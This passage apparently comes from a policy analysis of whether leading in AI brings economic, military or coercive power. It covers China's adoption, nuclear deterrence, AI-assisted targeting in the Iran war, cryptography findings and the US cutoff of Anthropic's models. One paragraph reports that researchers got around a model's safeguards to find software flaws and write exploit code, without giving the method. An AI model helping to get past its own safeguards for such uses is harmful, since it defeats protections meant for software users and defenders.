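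Other Chinese figures are much higher, but they leave out people who are less likely to use AI. S&P Global (2026) found that 89 percent of online Chinese adults used generative AI, a higher share than in India or South Korea. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports a survey by a recruitment website and several universities in which 47.8 percent of professionals used AI every day. The same article cites one of the few direct comparisons between firms, a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 81 percent of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent of companies worldwide.

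Some of the countries that use AI most don't build leading models. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates, and the United States ranked 24th, as CFR reports. Both smaller countries had invested heavily in fast internet and digital training.

### China's AI Plus plan

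China's government has made AI adoption a national goal. In August 2025, the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are a "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and society.

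The plan doesn't define the penetration rate. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan explains that Chinese targets of this kind are often too vague to measure and are mainly meant to tell officials and investors what the leadership wants. Local governments then compete to respond with subsidies, purchases and pilot projects. Much of the money is wasted, but Sheehan thinks earlier plans for the internet and AI sped up both industries.

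He sees three reasons why it may work less well this time. Local governments are short of cash because they earn less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. And fitting AI into a factory is much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. But the richest cities still have money, and most of China's AI companies and advanced factories are there.

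The evidence on the targets is patchy. Sina's *中国信通院等权威机构：2026年端侧AI渗透率达40.7%，为何能超越海外巨头引领行业？* (2026), a weak source, puts the share of smart devices with AI at 40.7 percent in 2026. If that is what the plan measures, the share has to rise by about 30 percentage points in about a year to meet the target.

China's official figures on the use of AI in industry are inconsistent. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that, according to the country's planning agency, AI penetration in "key industries" exceeds 80 percent. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent. The second figure is easier to interpret because it is a share of firms.

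Chinese companies have also found that using AI is easier than profiting from it. In a survey of 205 executives, 64 percent said their companies had moved AI into production, but 49 percent said returns were below expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). A Deloitte consultant told Yicai that many companies had added AI without changing how they worked. American and European firms have the same problem, so it doesn't put China at a particular disadvantage.

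### Robots and factories

China is stronger in manufacturing than in AI models. It installs more industrial robots than any other country, and Kahl and Mitre describe it as a pioneer of "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers in the United States lag behind finance and professional services in using AI, and that U.S. firms seldom use it in production or distribution.

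A robot that repeats the same weld doesn't need a frontier model, so the number of robots is a better measure of automation than of AI. Robots designed to handle unfamiliar situations are still unreliable. They succeed at 89.4 percent of tasks in simulations but only 12 percent in real homes, according to Caixin Global. If they improve, China could build and install them faster than its rivals, and they would help make up for its shrinking workforce.

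### Whether using AI matters more than building it

If AI is a tool that anyone can buy, a follower can gain almost as much as the leader. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, a country that uses it just as widely, but always six months later, would be only about 0.75 percent poorer. A country that has the best models but gets only half the benefit would fall about 8 percent behind in ten years. Cheap Chinese models strengthen this argument, since most office work doesn't require the best model.

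The argument weakens if AI brings very fast growth. If AI adds 15 percentage points to annual growth, a six-month delay leaves a follower's output about 7 percent lower than it would otherwise be. The argument also depends on followers having enough chips to run their models, and China does not have enough.

The opposing view is that the leader's companies earn the profits and use them to stay ahead. Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones and spend the money on researchers and computing power. He no longer thinks China is better placed in the long run, partly because the gap in computing power keeps widening. The top six models on one global usage ranking in 2026 were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), but popularity alone doesn't bring China the same income.

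American investment in AI is already raising growth. Lu Ting, an economist at the bank Nomura, said in June 2026 that AI was helping China's economy less than America's, and that China's AI investment was about a third as large as America's relative to the size of its economy (Ji, 2026, *AI has boosted the US economy*). But building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive. The bank JPMorgan Chase estimated in late 2025 that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their spending up to 2030, compared with about $50 billion at the time (Mint, *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*). If revenue falls far short, the investment that now favours the United States could shrink quickly.

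### Who keeps the gains

AI companies could earn that $650 billion and still leave most of the gains to others. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If AI makes it 16 percent larger in ten years, as Goldman Sachs estimates, the gain would be nearly $5 trillion a year in the United States alone. If Acemoglu is right, the gain would be about $200 billion, and the companies would have to find most of their revenue abroad or disappoint their investors.

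Competition between AI models pushes gains towards users. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small American firms that use AI often estimate that it saves them the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue, mostly because they pay for less outside help. They also estimate that they lose 7 percent of revenue because customers use AI instead of hiring them, so some of the savings are other firms' losses. In Gulf News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, a translator in Chengdu said that pay in his industry had fallen by more than half over the years, which benefits people who buy translations.

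Users in other countries gain too. In the survey Rai describes, American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3 percent over three years, while British executives expected 1.9 percent and German and Australian executives only 0.9 percent. Countries that buy the same models may therefore benefit very unequally. Suppliers such as TSMC and ASML can also profit without building models, and so can Japan, which according to CFR produces about 90 percent of some chipmaking chemicals.

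Poor countries are likely to gain least at first. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's shared data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures that CFR quotes, and many of their people lack internet access or basic digital skills. Cheap models don't provide either of these. The World Bank sees more promise in small, inexpensive applications, such as tools that help doctors analyse health data, which can work without a large data centre nearby.

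## From AI models to military superiority

Economic growth strengthens armed forces slowly. People who expect AI to bring dominance usually have a quicker route in mind, in which the leader gets weapons, intelligence or command systems so much better than anyone else's that other countries could not resist. For this to happen, the leader would have to turn its better models into working military systems before its rivals copied or offset them, and those systems would have to work against countries with nuclear weapons.

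### What earlier military firsts achieved

In December 1906 the British navy put HMS Dreadnought into service. It was faster than other battleships and carried ten heavy guns, while older ones had four. It made older battleships obsolete, which reduced the value of Britain's existing lead because Britain had more of them than anyone else. Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909. Britain stayed ahead until the First World War because its shipyards built more of the new battleships. Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain did, according to the scholar Robert Farley, cited in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

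The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet test of August 1949. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, but it gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe. In June 1948 it blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but he didn't use the bomb. The Western allies supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

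The monopoly may still have made Stalin more careful. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes or march into western Germany, although they far outnumbered Western troops in the region. The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft that could carry them. Destroying Soviet cities to reopen a road would also have been far out of proportion to the dispute.

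The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years, and the lead in AI models is about half a year. This shorter lead weakens an otherwise good argument for the AI race. A supporter could argue that the bomb was too destructive to be useful for coercing rivals, and that AI might provide something more usable, such as a way to disable a rival's forces without killing millions of people.

### Who adopts a new way of fighting

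A country can invent a military technology and still use it badly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* explains this with Horowitz's "adoption capacity theory", in which the speed at which armed forces take up an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the organisation has to change. The cost excludes poorer countries, while the need for organisational change often holds back the strongest ones, because it threatens the officers who rose to the top under the old system.

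The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships. At first they wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack by itself, and this transformed naval warfare. Other countries then found carriers difficult to copy, including the Soviet Union, which tried for decades and failed.

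Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018 and saw two possible futures. If armed forces mostly adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy it, and no country will stay far ahead. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century. Every European country had them, along with rifles and telegraphs, at about the same time, and Prussia gained an advantage by working out first how to combine them. But the most valuable military uses of AI, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, may have no commercial equivalent. The leader could then keep its advantage for longer, especially since military systems must withstand hacking and deliberate deception.

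The first of these futures looks closer to what has happened with AI models, which private companies build and rivals soon match. But Horowitz also expected a finished algorithm to need little computing power to run. That is no longer true of the best AI agents, so the United States' lead in chips would let it run far more of them than China could for intelligence analysis or cyberattacks, even if both countries had the same model.

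The theory also suggests that the United States might waste its lead. Horowitz thought the leading military power ran the greatest risk of failing to reorganise, and he already saw signs of this. Fighter pilots dominated the US Air Force, which was hesitant about drones. The navy had tested an advanced drone that could take off from and land on a carrier, but it then bought a drone to refuel piloted aircraft instead of developing an armed version.

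He considered whether the first country to develop AGI could make its military lead last. He thought it unlikely, because he doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event or that anyone would get far enough ahead to use it before others caught up.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A short lead in technology can turn into a long lead in weapons if the weapons are hard to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the nineteenth century. They contrast Germany's rapid imitation of the Dreadnought with China's struggle to match American fighter jets.

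*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, an interview by Gady (2019), explains why stolen plans aren't enough to copy a modern weapon. Such a weapon can have hundreds of thousands of parts, and a tiny flaw in one of them, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy it. Stolen plans leave out much of what the makers know, because that knowledge is spread among thousands of people who learned it by doing the work. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why.

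Farley questioned the comparison because the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth aircraft required new research. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time, and that the American F-22 fighter also improved on existing technology. The F-22 looks about as big as a marble on radar, while an earlier stealth aircraft looked about as big as a golf ball. Complexity may not be the only barrier to the spread of weapons, as The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that export controls and intellectual property law also slow it.

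A rival that can destroy an expensive weapon cheaply may not need to copy it. Gady pointed out that the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion and a long-range anti-ship missile at most a little over $1 million, so China could buy more than 10,000 missiles for the price of the ship. Mauro Gilli accepted that such countermeasures are often much cheaper, but replied that a new weapon can also force the other side to spend heavily on defence, as the American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to do. He added that China would hardly be building its own carriers if it thought missiles were enough.

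Events since 2019 have weakened parts of the Gillis' case. They wrote then that earlier fears of drone warfare looked "surreal", because they thought drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and harder to develop than most people admitted. Drones have since helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold back Russia. China has also made more progress than their account might suggest. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) describes several simultaneous revolutions in China's air and space forces. CNAS (2019) had already warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might be able to match American military technology.

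The AI model in a weapon is easy to copy because it is a file, but the rest of the weapon is as hard to copy as before. To use a stolen model in a fleet of drones, a country also needs sensors, radio links that resist jamming, factories, and people who have tested the whole system together. A lead in military AI could therefore last much longer than a lead in models, but it would belong to whichever country was best at building and combining the other parts. That country might be China, because it has greater manufacturing capacity.

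### What electricity did for armies

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology. They argue that such technologies improve many military tasks a little, make the factories that supply the army more productive, and take decades to have their full effect on war.

Armies and navies used electricity mainly for searchlights, telephones, radio and aiming guns. The Dreadnought, for example, depended on electrical equipment to direct its long-range fire. Before the First World War, popular writers had expected more spectacular weapons. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. By analogy with electricity, Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more for intelligence, communications, logistics and planning than for autonomous weapons.

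Adoption was slow even where the equipment was available. The US Navy could have begun using radio widely in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority over their ships. Armies also depended on civilian industry for skilled workers. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

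For this reason, Ding and Dafoe disagree with the idea that commercial technology makes countries' military power more equal. An army could not electrify just by buying a generator. Britain had a strong electrical industry and used radio very effectively in the First World War. Russia's industry was weak, and its army could not maintain or encrypt its communications properly. In August 1914 the Germans read detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men at the Battle of Tannenberg.

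Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so electricity may not have been the cause. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new technology that didn't need a broad industrial base. Russia did much better with them. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, and British submarines sank 15. The comparison supports their argument, but it covers only two countries and a small number of ships.

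If Ding and Dafoe are right, AI should widen the gap between countries with strong AI industries and those without. The United States and China both have strong AI industries, so each could gain an advantage over most other countries without gaining much over the other. AI may transform military power faster than electricity did, because armed forces can install new software on computers they already have. But they think common forecasts of 10 to 20 years are much too short. If so, a country that is behind would have a long time to respond.

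### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country can deter a far stronger enemy if it has a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet the United States can't invade it without risking a nuclear attack and has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that will accept the greater risk of nuclear war wins. On this view, better conventional weapons and faster economic growth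 would give the AI leader little power over a nuclear-armed rival.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that protection. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes his argument that AI would use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and billions of tiny drones would disable them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns more broadly that the only country with superintelligence could invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, though it doesn't claim to know which weapons. A report quoted by the Modern War Institute says such a country could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

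A successful first strike has to be almost perfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that applies game theory to the AI race, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is what the attacker loses by making the attempt. If I is small, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least as much as D. With a 95 percent chance, the prize must be worth at least about 5 percent of D. If retaliation could destroy most of the attacker's large cities, even 5 percent of D would be an enormous loss to accept for winning a dispute.

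The probability of destroying every target falls quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose an enemy has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 50 only 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each. In practice, the chances would not be fully independent, since one breakthrough in sensors could expose every launcher and one mistake could save them all.

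*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this logic does not apply to AGI, because the leader would dominate the follower completely and face no second strike. But this assumes complete dominance, which is the point in dispute. If even a few of the follower's submarines could survive and fire, the nuclear formula would still apply.

Strategists have proposed three main ways for AI to defeat a second-strike force. The most discussed is finding the hidden weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while AI combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost instantly. At sea, sensors could monitor narrow passages that submarines must use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy has sponsored research on using AI to track submarines better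 than people can.

Physics limits what such sensors can detect. Goldstein and Salib note that the faint noise of a submarine's engine is hard to pick out across an ocean, however intelligent the listener. Fearon cites work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too complex for any computer, and that the defender can use decoys to make it as complex as they like. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships.

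The second route is missile defence. A country with a perfect missile shield would not need to find an enemy's missiles before they were launched. Fearon thinks building such a shield is even harder than carrying out a disarming first strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably are difficult to intercept, and cheap decoys force the defender to deal with far more objects. Even a perfect shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon.

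The third route is a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders. This would use AI's existing strengths in software. But Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are not networked and can run on technology from the 1950s. Fearon adds that governments can separate command systems from other networks more strictly and protect orders with codes printed on paper. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the enemy restored communications. No one could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, and even a superintelligence might struggle to estimate the chance of success.

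The strongest part of Fearon's reply is his argument that countermeasures would work. Some, such as decoys, are cheap, but he accepts that other ways of restoring deterrence could be expensive and dangerous. Goldstein and Salib mention that a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack could let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or build a system that launched them automatically. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

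Countermeasures could also come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new class of missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI revealed a weakness in the design, the navy could not replace the fleet within months. But a defender could move its submarines, change its codes or add decoys much sooner. The attacker would also face delays, because it would have to build and position many sensors and drones, which a rival might notice.

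All these replies assume limits on what AI could do. Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy officers, though he regards such powers as fanciful. Goldstein and Salib are less certain that deterrence would survive, but they warn against imagining AI that can do anything. On present evidence, a lead of months would not let one nuclear power disarm another. An intelligence explosion could change this if it also led quickly to new hardware. Governments might consider a preventive attack if they merely believed this would happen.

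### Power over countries without nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect an AI superpower to win more wars in third countries, even if it could not attack its main rival directly. They argue that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

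This would be a large gain, and it is the most plausible way for an AI lead to bring military power. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon agrees that early users of AI might seize disputed territory, or stop others from seizing it. He says better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

He guesses that the technology will favour defence once both sides have it. An attacker has to cross open ground, where better surveillance can find it and more accurate weapons can hit it. If so, the leader would gain most in a short period before its rivals caught up, and perhaps less after that. Similarly, Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides did.

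### Speed in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave an early indication of what AI can do for a strong army. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system grew out of Project Maven, which Horowitz described in 2018 as an effort to analyse drone video. The move from analysing video to choosing targets on this scale took about nine years, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity.

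One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

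Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision on each strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Human approval is a weaker safeguard at this pace. One person checking all 1,000 targets would have had only 86 seconds for each. A large staff working in parallel could take longer, but they would still depend on the same intelligence, and if it was out of date, AI would have helped them act on old errors faster.

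Speed has military value because enemy launchers and commanders can move before a slower force reaches them. It is much less clear whether speed brought political results. A government gives in when it fears the consequences of resisting more than it dislikes the demands, and hitting a week's worth of targets in one day may not change that choice. The deaths in Minab could also have hardened resistance in Iran and weakened support for the war elsewhere.

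The war is a poor test of AI's effect on the balance of power in any case. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had far stronger conventional forces long before it used AI to pick targets. According to CNAS, American technology gave the United States decisive superiority over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War. An American victory over Iran would therefore reveal little about how AI would perform against China.

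### How long a codebreaking advantage lasts

A short lead could also be valuable in intelligence. During the First World War, Britain broke German diplomatic codes and read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring America into the war. Ding and Dafoe also report that many people considered British radio intelligence the single most important factor in defeating German submarines. Neither success required better weapons, but both depended on the Germans continuing to trust their codes.

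On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately and told the US government first, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

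Nobody outside a small group knows how much the weaknesses would let an intelligence agency read. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and others use online. If the weaknesses did expose valuable messages, the United States would have an advantage until its targets changed their cryptography or its rivals learned to exploit them too.

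The announcement probably shortened both periods. Other governments learned from it that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which gives followers a reason to look. Two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, so a third could plausibly do so too. A Chinese laboratory would take about half a year to find them if it were as far behind in this work as Chinese developers are in models generally. It might take longer, since Chinese models have been weaker at hacking, or less time if someone stole the method.

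Changing the cryptography will take longer than that for many users. Both companies now plan to finish switching to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. But old algorithms are built into equipment all over the world, and in 2022 the White House set 2035 as its target for federal systems. An agency that has stored old messages can also decrypt them later, even after the sender has changed to a safer method.

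Careful governments would probably protect their most important communications within months, while careless ones would remain exposed for years. The United States could learn a great deal in that time. However, its own companies and citizens use the same algorithms, so once China found the weaknesses too, each country could read some of the other's messages. The companies and the government therefore had reason to warn people, even though a warning makes spying harder. Keeping quiet would have prolonged the US advantage but left the country's own networks at risk.

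### When the stronger army still loses

The United States has lost wars against opponents with much worse technology. In Vietnam it controlled the air and tried to automate part of the fighting by dropping thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes that supplied communist forces in the south. Computers in Thailand used the sensors' signals to direct bombers. The supplies kept coming, and in 1972 North Vietnam attacked the south with hundreds of tanks. American combat troops left the following year, and Saigon fell in 1975.

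In Afghanistan, American forces and their local allies removed the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001. Over the next 20 years, they used drones, satellites and guided bombs against an enemy without an air force. But the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, while the Americans were still leaving. The 1991 victory over Iraq, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model of technological superiority, left Saddam Hussein in power. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for most of a decade.

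In each of these wars, the United States had the means to destroy what it could find. But it also needed local governments that people would obey and fight for, and it cared less about the result than its opponents did. North Vietnam and the Taliban could win by continuing to fight until Americans decided the war was no longer worth fighting.

AI could weaken that strategy. Horowitz observes that it can reduce the risk to soldiers and the burden of war on the public, which would let a democracy fight for longer. Cheap drones and constant surveillance could also make it much harder for insurgents to hide, so an AI-equipped army may be able to hold more territory than the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan suggest. But the occupier would still have to find people willing to run the country on its behalf, and its rivals could give the insurgents drones and open-weight models.

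## Power through other countries' dependence

A country that leads in AI might be able to coerce other governments without fighting. If their banks, hospitals and ministries could not work without its models, cloud services and chips, it could threaten to withdraw them. The United States already has this kind of power over international payments and the internet, and its record there gives some idea of how much power AI could add.

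### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace this power to the shape of networks. Newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. To do either, the government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey.

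"Weaponized Interdependence" uses as its main example SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT refused to share its records with governments in the 1990s, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury demanded them by subpoena. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Reconnecting them was one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, so the cutoff helped to win concessions.

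The United States has used its power over the internet mostly for surveillance. Much of the world's data passes through American companies, and the National Security Agency collected it on a huge scale. But the government had few legal means of forcing those companies to cut off other countries, and it thought an open internet served American interests.

Farrell and Newman warn that a country that uses such power too often will drive others to build alternatives. This has happened slowly, if at all, with the dollar. *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (Bertaut, von Beschwitz and Curcuru, 2025) reports that the dollar made up 58 percent of the world's disclosed currency reserves in 2024, down from 72 percent in 2001 but the same as in 2022, when the United States and its allies imposed sweeping financial sanctions on Russia. The dollar was on one side of 89 percent of foreign exchange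 transactions in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The U.S. Dollar's Role as a Reserve Currency* (2026). Prasad (2026) finds that its share of international payments has recently risen.

Countries that fear American sanctions have few good alternatives to the dollar. Bertaut and colleagues point out that the euro, yen and pound belong to American allies that also imposed sanctions on Russia, and that China does not let people exchange its currency freely.

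The leverage has lasted for decades, but it has limits. Countries may accept economic harm rather than comply, as Russia did when sanctions damaged its economy without making it leave Ukraine. The United States also needed others' help to use SWIFT as leverage. When it abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018, SWIFT again disconnected key Iranian institutions, but this time the European Union objected, and Germany's foreign minister suggested that Europe build its own payment channels.

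### The American AI package

Washington hopes to build a comparable position in AI. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, creating a programme to sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. But the packages remain subject to American export controls, so buyers have no assurance that Washington won't cut them off.

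Each part of a package would give Washington a different kind of leverage. A company that hosts a model can switch it off within hours, but customers can often replace it almost as quickly. A country that already has chips can keep using them for years, but it has few other places to buy more. Cloud services may give the most leverage, because a provider can shut off both computing power and a customer's access to its own data, and moving a ministry's records elsewhere can take months.

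Few countries could switch to a domestic cloud, because the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. Europe announced about $47 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, about 7 percent of what American companies plan to spend in a single year.

AI could also be useful for surveillance. People ask AI models about their business plans, legal problems and software, and the company that hosts the model receives every question. American officials could probably demand some of these records from American companies, as they have demanded emails.

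### Nineteen days without Fable

American export controls had long focused on chips and chipmaking tools, not on access to AI models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes. That changed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence.

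On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

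Fable was unavailable worldwide for 19 days, until 1 July. Some American organisations got Mythos back after two weeks, on 26 June. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, it was still discussing access for other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing this down, reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could already get from a Chinese company.

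Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

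The episode showed that Washington could cut foreigners off from a model within hours and without warning its allies. Washington asked them for nothing, so it was not trying to coerce them. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the cutoff a hasty response to a security scare and argues that the United States has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on its allies. It was also a mild test of dependence, because the models were three days old and hardly anyone abroad could have come to rely on them. Cutting off every American model and cloud service would do far more damage, but American companies would also lose far more revenue.

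Even so, the shutdown alarmed European governments. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and researchers called the shutdown a wake-up call, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Later that month, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's top digital official, most wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it.

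But France had held up the decision to join until it got informal assurances that the European Union would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chipmaking machines. So Europe also has something the United States needs, and it bargained over it with some success, though not over access to AI.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models weaken both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, because developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that users run themselves. The best Chinese open-weight models are only about half a year behind the American frontier and cost much less to run. Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible, although the European Union has become much warier of Chinese technology.

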